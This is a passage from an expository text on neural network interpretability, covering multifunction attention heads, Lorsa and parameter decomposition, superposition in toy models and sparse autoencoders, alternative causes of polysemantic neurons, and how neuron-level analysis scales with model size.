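A head can also have more than one function. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of successor heads in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. These heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but other researchers found that they also help with acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. A researcher who tested a successor head only on days and numbers would describe it correctly for those inputs but miss its other functions. Many heads have no obvious function, and He and colleagues cite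 a study that found no interpretation for more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2.

Several heads can also share one function. The additivity that makes it easy to separate heads is also what allows this. If two heads have the same attention pattern A, their combined output is

Σ_j A_ij (W_OV¹ + W_OV²) x_j

Only the sum of the two OV matrices affects the rest of the model. Training can divide that sum between the heads in many ways, within the limit on how much each head can copy, and there is no reason for the division to match concepts people would recognise.

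*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that small transformers that had to keep track of several independent quantities could divide the work among their heads in different ways. Some heads specialised in one quantity, some worked together on one, and others contributed to several. The division depended partly on the number of heads and the course of training. Individual attention patterns could look meaningless even when the heads together carried out the correct computation. The paper recovers that computation by combining the patterns with what each head writes about a particular quantity.

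He et al. propose that a layer's elementary operations, or attention units, may each be spread over several heads, and that one head may contain parts of many units. They call this attention superposition, and cite a constructed example in which two heads implement five units. If trained models work the same way, a single head's attention pattern can mislead because it mixes several units and shows only part of each.

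### Splitting heads into smaller units

To look for such units, He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It contains thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction. If w_v is the direction that a small head reads, its activation at position i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

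The replacement keeps only the small heads with the largest activations at each token. He et al. trained it to reproduce the original layer's output in two models, using text sampled from 800 million tokens for each model.

| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Small heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Small heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
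| Separate QK matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Replacement parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Some small heads are more specific versions of known ones. One acts as an induction head only for the word "you", and two heads in layer 5 of Pythia contribute almost equally to this small head. Other small heads, in Llama, respond to numbers. For "36+62=", three of these bring information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

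About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to operations spread over several original heads. This supports the idea that heads share functions, but it also suggests that most of the operations happen mainly within one original head. The large number of small heads is weaker evidence that each original head has many functions, because a small head can write only one direction. Lorsa therefore has to split any head that copies several kinds of information, even if that head has a single purpose.

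He and colleagues also compared automated descriptions of the small heads with descriptions of SAE features for the same layers. Across 24 comparisons, the small heads scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. The small heads were therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features, but the test did not include the original heads.

Lorsa has several limitations. Its small heads share QK matrices in groups of 64 or 128, so they are not fully independent, and most of them are inactive. Each replacement covers only one layer. He and colleagues tried to find small heads that work together across layers, as previous-token heads and induction heads do, but their early attempts failed.

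Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also divided the QK matrices, but by a different method. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and training favors using few of them on any token. A head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, so a researcher can remove one pair and see how the attention pattern changes.

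In the second attention layer, one head placed about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally count as the previous-token head. But Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of subcomponents that produced attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced this attention in every head that had much of it. The heads seemed to copy mostly different information from the previous token, which might explain why the model uses several, but the evidence for this is weak because the overlap between what they copy was close to what random matrices would give.

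The same head also attended to the most recent boundaries in the text, because its query subcomponent interacted with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Other heads contributed at shorter or longer distances. Neither "previous-token head" nor "boundary head" would fully describe any of these heads.

These smaller units reproduce the model only approximately. When the model ran with only the subcomponents that the method marked as needed on each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal would harm the model's predictions. Removing those found by a short search changed the output moderately, but removing those found by a longer search made the predictions almost unrelated to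 the original ones. Some of the subcomponents marked as unneeded must therefore still matter in combination, so an explanation that leaves them out may miss part of how the heads work.

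## Why one neuron often responds to unrelated things

Like attention heads, many neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that each feature then cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several features. But features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, so it is not obvious why training would produce this arrangement.

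### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied this with artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into a shorter vector h, with m entries, and then reconstructs it:

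h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions. The vector b is a learned offset. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Suppose five equally important features share two dimensions. The model could give two features a dimension each and ignore the other three. Or it could space five directions of length 1 at 72-degree intervals, like the corners of a pentagon:

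| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and all other pairs have cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value x, and b is zero, then

WᵀWx = (x, 0.31x, −0.81x, −0.81x, 0.31x)

ReLU removes the two negative entries, leaving an error of 0.31x on each of two features, for a total squared error of about 0.19x². A model that ignored three features would make a squared error of x² whenever one of those three was active, or 0.6x² on average. So the pentagon is better, but only because of the ReLU. Without it, the negative overlaps would also count as errors, and the total would be 1.5x². Elhage and colleagues likewise found that a purely linear model never benefits from representing more features than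 it has dimensions.

A negative offset can remove the positive overlaps as well. With directions of length 1.2 and an offset of −0.45, the model reconstructs a value of 1 as 0.99 and the other four features as zero, but it is much less accurate for weaker values. The trained models similarly combined slightly negative offsets with longer directions.

All this assumes that only one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1 and b is zero, the model outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. If all five features have the value 1, their directions cancel and h is zero. The pentagon therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Two or more features are active on 2.3% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, and on 81% of inputs when each is active half the time.

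The loss is a weighted sum of the losses on inputs with zero, one, two or more active features. As S approaches 1, the weight on inputs with k active features shrinks in proportion to (1 − S)^k, so the inputs with the most interference contribute the least. In training, the model represented only the two most important features when features were dense, and produced the pentagon when they were sparse and equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap but the model still drops some, from full representation, where it keeps them all.

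Two features can also share a space with much less interference when it has many more than two dimensions. In a layer with 512 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value.

The first coordinate of h is positive for three of the five features, responding strongly to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5. But this hidden layer has no privileged basis. For any rotation O, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so replacing W with OW leaves the output unchanged. Yet rotating the pentagon by 36 degrees makes the first coordinate positive for two features instead of three. The pentagon therefore explains why features overlap, but not why a neuron, whose axis is not arbitrary, would respond to several of them.

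### Adding a nonlinearity to the hidden layer

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They gave this model ten features and five neurons, and made each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were dense, neurons were monosemantic, meaning each represented one feature. As features became sparser, more neurons represented several features, and at some levels of sparsity the same model had both kinds of neuron.

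This model's weakness is that reconstructing the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has its own offset, training makes it large enough to keep every neuron positive, so the ReLU has no effect. The researchers therefore also trained a model to output the absolute value of each feature, which now ranged from −1 to 1. This task requires the nonlinearity, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

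Computing the absolute value of one feature normally takes two neurons, so the model's 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. The researchers gave it 100 features. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense. With sparse features, neurons represented several and still computed useful approximations of the absolute values. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

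Many of the other neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, while their weaker ones would come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues called the resemblance to real language models suggestive. Shabalin and Piotrowski's later results for Gemma fit this pattern.

The weights also showed how a shared neuron can help compute the outputs for two features. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which gives B the correct output of 1 and adds only ¼ to A. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives A the correct output of 1 but adds 4 to B. In the trained model, a second neuron strongly suppressed B's output in that case, and the final ReLU set any negative result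 to zero.

Which features share a direction depends partly on how often they occur together. In the two-dimensional models, features that tended to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together were more likely to overlap. This may be why a polysemantic neuron responds to things that seem so unrelated, such as cat faces and car fronts.

### A transformer with 512 neurons

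Even small language models can have neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a single-block transformer trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. Its MLP layer had 512 ReLU neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A small model has to predict the same varied text as a large one, but with fewer neurons. The toy model suggests that this should lead to more sharing of neurons among unrelated features.

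Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly studied the dictionary with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. They left out 168 features that never activated and 292 that activated extremely rarely and had other odd properties.

For the main comparison, one of the researchers rated how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. He separately judged texts from different parts of each unit's activation range, 412 ranges in all, to avoid relying only on the texts that activated it most strongly. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activating texts and the tokens that the unit made more likely. He considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored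 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis.

The researchers also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, explain each unit and then predict its activation on 540 new tokens, half from excerpts chosen to cover the activation range. Claude did considerably better on features than on neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the unit would make a given token more likely. It averaged 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

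The last result is in some ways the most convincing, even though the gap is smaller than in the human ratings. Training an SAE rewards having few active features, which favours selective ones, so we would expect them to do well when judged on the texts that activate them. But the SAE was not trained on how the layer's activations affected the model's output. The human ratings also depend on the judgement of one person, who was involved in the research.

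#### A feature for Arabic script

One feature responded to text in Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues checked the top 20 examples for every neuron in the layer and found one Arabic text in total. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This fits the toy model, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. In the SAE's dictionary, the feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. A researcher who examined all 512 neurons one at a time would probably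 never have suspected that the layer represented Arabic script.

Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and published his results alongside the paper. He found that 4% of the features had directions that a single neuron accounted for well, and another 4% had directions that two to ten neurons accounted for well. The remaining 92% were spread across more neurons.

The features captured only part of what the layer did. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction removed 21% of the layer's improvement to the model's predictions. With an SAE of 131,072 features, the loss was 5.5%. Later work has raised further doubts about whether learned features are the right units.

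### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

Finding interpretable features in a layer of polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that methods like SAEs can find such features even without superposition. It cites a 2024 study in which polysemantic neurons formed although there were no more features than neurons. This could happen in several ways.

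#### Features that do not line up with neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the other along (−0.6, 0.8). The second neuron responds to both features, yet their directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about rotated features in general.

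A layer may also mix its inputs because doing so helps it compute something. To multiply two numbers x and y, it can approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. A neuron that helps with the first square responds to large x and to large y. Someone who thinks of x and y as the features would call this neuron polysemantic, even though the layer represents only two numbers.

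Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe polysemanticity as a consequence of the freedom to change basis. In their example, one network represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another network with the same behaviour could represent them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), where the first coordinate is positive for all three.

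This is correct for a purely linear network, but an elementwise nonlinearity removes most of the freedom to change basis. Godfrey and colleagues proved that with ReLU, the weights can compensate only for reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. The change of basis in this example is not of this kind.

Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that their argument requires a network without nonlinearities, and that activation functions encourage some alignment with neurons. But their own examples of polysemantic neurons come from the image classifier ResNet-50, which has nonlinearities. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Each neuron's output is an average of values that have just passed through a ReLU, so the network's existing weights cannot absorb a change of basis there. Godfrey and colleagues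 also found that rotating a ResNet-50's activations made fewer units interpretable, which would be surprising if its axes were arbitrary.

Nothing in the architecture favors the individual axes of the residual stream, or of the vectors that attention and MLP layers add to it, so mixed responses along those axes need no special explanation. Even in the MLP's hidden layer, the nonlinearity doesn't force each feature onto its own neuron, so training can still leave perpendicular features spread over several neurons.

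#### Neurons that stay ambiguous

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, training can also leave a neuron with several meanings even when the layer has room to separate them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly describes polysemanticity as a state that training can settle into even if good performance doesn't require it.

The loss function can favour polysemantic neurons even when superposition is impossible. While trying to train models without superposition, Bricken and colleagues made models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, which needs combinations of active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

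Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and gives the other three tokens equal probability in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Responding to both A and B makes the neuron harder to interpret but improves the model's predictions.

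#### Neurons that respond to a word

Some neurons may look polysemantic only because researchers sort their examples by meaning. If a neuron is active on "bank" in texts about both lenders and riversides, standard measures count this as two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the effect of the word from that of its meaning by comparing the same word with different meanings and different words with the same meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word consistently produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. Shared words can't explain why a neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, which have no words in common.

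#### Representations that are not sums of directions

Superposition assumes that features are directions that add up, but a network could also store information in other ways. Elhage and colleagues give an example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

Here ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. If Z is 10, x is 0.37 and y is 0.62, then t is 0.362. The first decimal place roughly stores x, and the rest stores y. A single coordinate would depend on two unrelated quantities, and no linear map could separate them. A network can't make the sudden jumps the formula requires, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. On evenly spread random numbers, such a scheme lost less information than linear compression, even with Z as low as 3. The researchers still doubt that models use such schemes much, because networks consist mostly of linear steps and would need several layers to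 unpack the numbers.

A neuron may also respond to unrelated things because the network uses a compositional code, in which only the combination of neuron values identifies an object. For example, four shapes in four colours make 16 objects, and four neurons that are either on or off have 16 combinations. If each object gets its own combination, every neuron is on for eight objects, which need not have anything in common. Whether this counts as superposition depends on what the features are. Elhage and colleagues treat the objects as features, which makes the code an extreme form of superposition that works only if one object appears at a time. If the four on/off values are the features, there is no superposition.

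### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should be observable |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Describing the layer takes more directions than it has neurons, and features interfere when they are active together |
| Features not aligned with neurons | Perpendicular directions, no more numerous than the neurons, describe the layer without interference |
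| Ambiguous neurons | Nothing else in the layer distinguishes a neuron's several meanings |
| Shared words | The neuron stays active when the meaning changes but the word does not |
| Nonlinear representation | A nonlinear classifier can recover the feature from the activations, but no linear one can |
| Compositional code | A sparse description needs about one dictionary entry for each item, and changing one neuron can turn an item into an unrelated one |

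Much of the evidence cited for superposition doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives. Nanda's finding that most features involve many neurons would be just as likely if the features were perpendicular to each other but not aligned with neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that successful linear classifiers and steering can show that a feature has a direction, but not that the space holds more features than it has dimensions.

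The number of features seems like better evidence, though it may partly reflect the size of the SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had 3,636 features left after their exclusions, about seven times the number of neurons, but a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The next had three, and the one after that had more.

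Interference is harder to explain in other ways. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random seed and found an Arabic feature there too. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 across 40 million tokens, but their effects on the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. Both clearly promoted Arabic characters, while their small effects on other tokens looked like random noise. We would expect this if each feature shared its neurons with others and the sharing differed between models. This evidence is still indirect, because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

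Failing to find a direction can also be misleading, because researchers may be looking for the wrong features. In another comment published with the toy models, Nanda describes a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could recover the state of each square with a nonlinear classifier but not with a linear one, which suggested a nonlinear representation. Nanda then found that linear classifiers worked if they classified pieces as "my colour" or "the opponent's colour" instead of black or white.

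### Features that need two coordinates

Some features may need more than one dimension. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day about 51 degrees further on. Day k, counting Monday as 0, has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A neuron aligned with it would respond to Monday and more weakly to Tuesday and Sunday, so someone describing it from its top examples would probably label it "Monday".

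A slightly tilted axis would give all seven days different values, but going forward a day would still raise the value for some days and lower it for others. On a circle, adding days is a rotation. To move a point at angle θ forward by an angle α, the model needs

cos(θ + α) = cos θ cos α − sin θ sin α

so even the new first coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to search for such features automatically. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, it found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations that wrap around, such as finding the day four days after Friday. This matters because days could form a circle in the activations without the model using it.

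One circular feature can be hard to tell from separate features arranged in a ring. In the toy model, five independent features formed a pentagon, and seven could form a similar ring without having any natural order. The positions between the points help distinguish the two cases. If the days of the week form one two-dimensional feature, a position between Monday and Tuesday should mean something in between, whereas if they are separate features, each day has its own direction and distance from the centre indicates how strongly that day is present.

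The 2024 paper favours the first view because it found that the circles reflect time as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the days form a ring. One of its experiments measured where Llama 3.1 8B's activations fell relative to a fitted ring, using 6,720 sentences that vary the balance between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". If the days are spokes, a researcher could still describe each one separately by its direction, whereas a true ring would need a single description that covers both coordinates.

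## What changes as models get larger

A common view is that inspecting single units stops working in large models. This could mean that a large model has too many units to inspect, that each unit is harder to interpret, or that each behaviour involves more units. A faster way to describe neurons would help if the only problem were their number, but not if most of them had no clear meaning. Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, each behaviour could involve too many of them for anyone to follow.

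### How many units there are

A model's neuron count is the number of layers multiplied by the number of neurons in each layer. The table also shows how long it would take one person, working 2,000 hours a year, to spend ten minutes on every neuron.

| Model | Neurons | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 × 53,248 = 6,709,248 | about 560 |
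| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 × 385 × 3,072 = 72,145,920 | about 6,000 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses a router to send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek released it in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on each token, according to NVIDIA's *Deepseek AI* (2026). A copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 61 layers and 3,072 neurons per expert. In each layer, the router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. According to the notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, all 61 layers contain experts, because the model has none of the ordinary MLP layers its predecessor had.

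The model uses only about 1.3 million of these 72 million neurons on any one token. This saves computing time but makes the neurons harder to study. If the router used its 384 experts equally often, each would process one token in 64, so a researcher would need 64 times as much text to see the same number of tokens pass through a given neuron.

Attention heads are far less numerous than neurons, so the problem of sheer numbers mostly concerns neurons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads in each layer, or 7,808 altogether, and one person could spend ten minutes on each in about eight months. Ten minutes would not be enough to learn much about a head, though, since the study of multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla took many months for one behaviour.

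The number of possible interactions between units grows much faster than the number of units. GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs of neurons. Llama 3.1 405B has 182 times as many neurons and about 33,000 times as many pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take 94 working years for GPT-2 small and about three million for the larger model. Probably only a tiny fraction of the interactions are interesting, so nobody would check every pair. Researchers would still have to find the interesting ones, even after describing every neuron.

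Automation removes most of the labour of writing descriptions. Choi and colleagues paid 4.6 cents per neuron for Llama 3.1 8B. At that price, describing every neuron would cost about $310,000 for Llama 3.1 405B and $3.3 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The true cost would be higher because larger models cost more to run, but a large AI company could afford it.

The descriptions would be no more reliable, though. Even among the GPT-2 XL neurons with the highest-scoring explanations, about half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its explanation. Such errors are a bigger problem when there are more neurons to search. If an automated method wrongly described one neuron in 1,000 as responding to medical advice, a search for that topic would return about 37 wrong neurons in GPT-2 small. At ten minutes each, a researcher could check them in six hours. The same search in Llama 3.1 405B would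 return about 6,700, which would take more than half a working year to check. It would also miss every relevant neuron whose description left out the topic.

### Finding features with a few neurons

GPT-4's explanations scored lower on larger models, but a low score can also mean that the method missed a simple function. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from features instead and asked how few neurons are needed to detect each one. They used seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. EleutherAI trained these models on the same data in the same order, so differences between them probably come from size.

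Their tool was the k-sparse probe. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons from one layer. If S is the set of neurons it uses, it predicts that the feature is present when

Σ_{i∈S} w_i h_i + b > 0

where the weights w_i and the offset b come from training. The hard part is choosing S. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 730 billion different sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore started with the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and trained again, going from 256 neurons down to one.

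"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" trained probes on the activations of 1 to 256 neurons to detect more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech, word pairs and people's occupations. It then calculated each probe's F1 score on new text. If one neuron scores nearly as well as 256, it matches the feature closely. If the score keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons, the information is spread out, but the individual neurons may still be easy to interpret. For example, a model could recognise athletes through separate neurons for football, baseball and basketball, each with an obvious meaning.

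A probe's result depends on the negative examples, as with tests of descriptions. For example, a probe for politicians trained against random words could pick out a neuron that responds to people's names in general.

#### Neurons for French, Go code and patents

The clearest neurons responded to the kind of text a token came from. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons mostly in the middle layers, including ones for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go code. The matches were imperfect, since the French neuron also responded to French names in non-French text and many of the code neurons were inactive in comments.

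The larger models still had clear neurons of this kind, but each had much less effect. Setting a single neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. Perhaps more neurons contribute to the same function in the larger model, or others compensate when one is set to zero. In either case, a neuron in the larger model could be just as easy to describe as in the smaller one.

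#### Word pairs in the early layers

The results in early layers were very different. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each pair, they compared texts that ended with the whole pair with texts that ended with one of its words next to some other word. Many single neurons distinguished the two sets of texts almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

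Automating the explanations from top examples alone would not have solved the problem. One of these neurons, in the smallest model, responded to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". An automated explainer given only those examples would probably have described it as a neuron for a German word.

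Together, a few such neurons can still detect a word pair. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the summed activations of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, although each neuron also responded to other phrases. If each neuron responded to a random 1% of all word pairs, any one of them would be a poor detector, but only one pair in a million would activate all three by chance. Word pairs are well suited to this combined detection because only one pair can end at any given token.

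This is good evidence for superposition, though nobody counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues argue that text contains more useful features than a model has neurons, since GPT-3 probably recognises more people's names than it has neurons (roughly five million). They also found that single neurons detected the word pairs better than random directions did, so the features' directions were not simply arbitrary. In models of every size, neurons in about the first quarter of the layers tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative offsets, as the researchers' idealised model of superposition predicts. This pattern therefore does not suggest that larger models are worse in this respect.

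#### Mixed trends with size

On average, it took fewer neurons to detect a feature in larger models. The number fell for programming languages and facts about people, for example, but changed little for parts of speech and word pairs. For some of the simplest properties of text, it took the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, and that it can also split one neuron's role among several. For example, a small model might have a single neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and words capitalized for emphasis. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the large model, even though each of these neurons has a more specific meaning.

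However, as with the sentiment neuron, the best match for a chosen feature is weak evidence about a typical neuron. The best of 524,288 neurons should match a feature better than the best of 12,288, even if neurons in the two models are equally clear on average. Some features had no single neuron that matched them well. A probe for false statements of fact needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and the researchers suspect that it was detecting surprise rather than falsehood. The study is therefore good evidence that larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, still have clear neurons, but it does not show whether these neurons become more or less common.

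### Does a wider model need less superposition?

If neurons have several meanings because there are too few dimensions for all the features, a wider model might have less need to share them. But it might also use the extra space to represent more features. *Emergent phases of superposition* shows that both can happen, using the toy model that compresses features into a smaller space. The model had 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow networks dropped some features, but still represented more than they had dimensions. As the network became wider, the number of features per dimension rose at first. It peaked at about the width where every feature fitted in, then fell because there were no more features to add. The paper estimates that this critical width m* grows as

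m* ~ E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For the toy model, the right-hand side is about 265, although the true width also depends on a constant factor. If some features are more common than others, as in real text, the network has to be wider to represent them all.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlap between the directions that a model's final matrix uses for different tokens, in four families of language models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the residual stream. For random directions, this scaling lowers a typical cosine similarity from about 0.036 at a width of 768 to 0.011 at 8,192. The wider models still had far more tokens than dimensions, but two tokens interfered less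 on average.

The part of the models' loss that depends on width fell at nearly the same rate, which fits the theory that interference limits performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats this match as a reason for further tests, not confirmation. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m.

Neither study shows that neurons become clearer in wider models. Liu and colleagues counted each token as a feature, so the vocabulary fixed the number of features, but a model may learn more features as it grows. Both studies also concern spaces in which no nonlinearity acts on the individual coordinates, so they cannot show how features are divided among MLP neurons.

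### Circuits in models of different sizes

The small effect of the French neuron in the largest Pythia model suggests that large models spread some of their work over more units. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked at the effect of scale more broadly. They found circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. The circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers rather than individual neurons. The tasks were choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, matching a pronoun to a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

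To find each circuit, they used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from a contrasting sentence, such as one with the names swapped. They ranked the connections by this estimate and searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

For the name task, models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same method as GPT-2 small. All had name movers and S-inhibition heads, although the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. The method was more stable than the heads that carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after about 30 billion, while other heads took over. Studying a small model can therefore tell researchers what kinds of heads to look for in a larger one, but they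 still have to locate those heads in the larger model.

Larger models tended to have circuits with more parts. The correlation between model size and the average number of parts was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for both names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.72 in either direction about one time in nine. The averages also cover all stages of training, including early ones, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little.

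A circuit can also gain parts while using a smaller share of the model, because larger models have more parts in total. The smallest model has 54 attention heads and MLP layers, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,056. The number of parts also does not show how many neurons are involved, because an MLP layer counts as one part whether it has 2,048 neurons, as in the smallest model, or 10,240, as in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

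### Does attention design matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers affects circuit size more than the number of parameters does. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Standard attention gives each head its own keys and values, while grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set, called a key–value head. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% damage on each task. The last column uses facts that all three models in a family knew.

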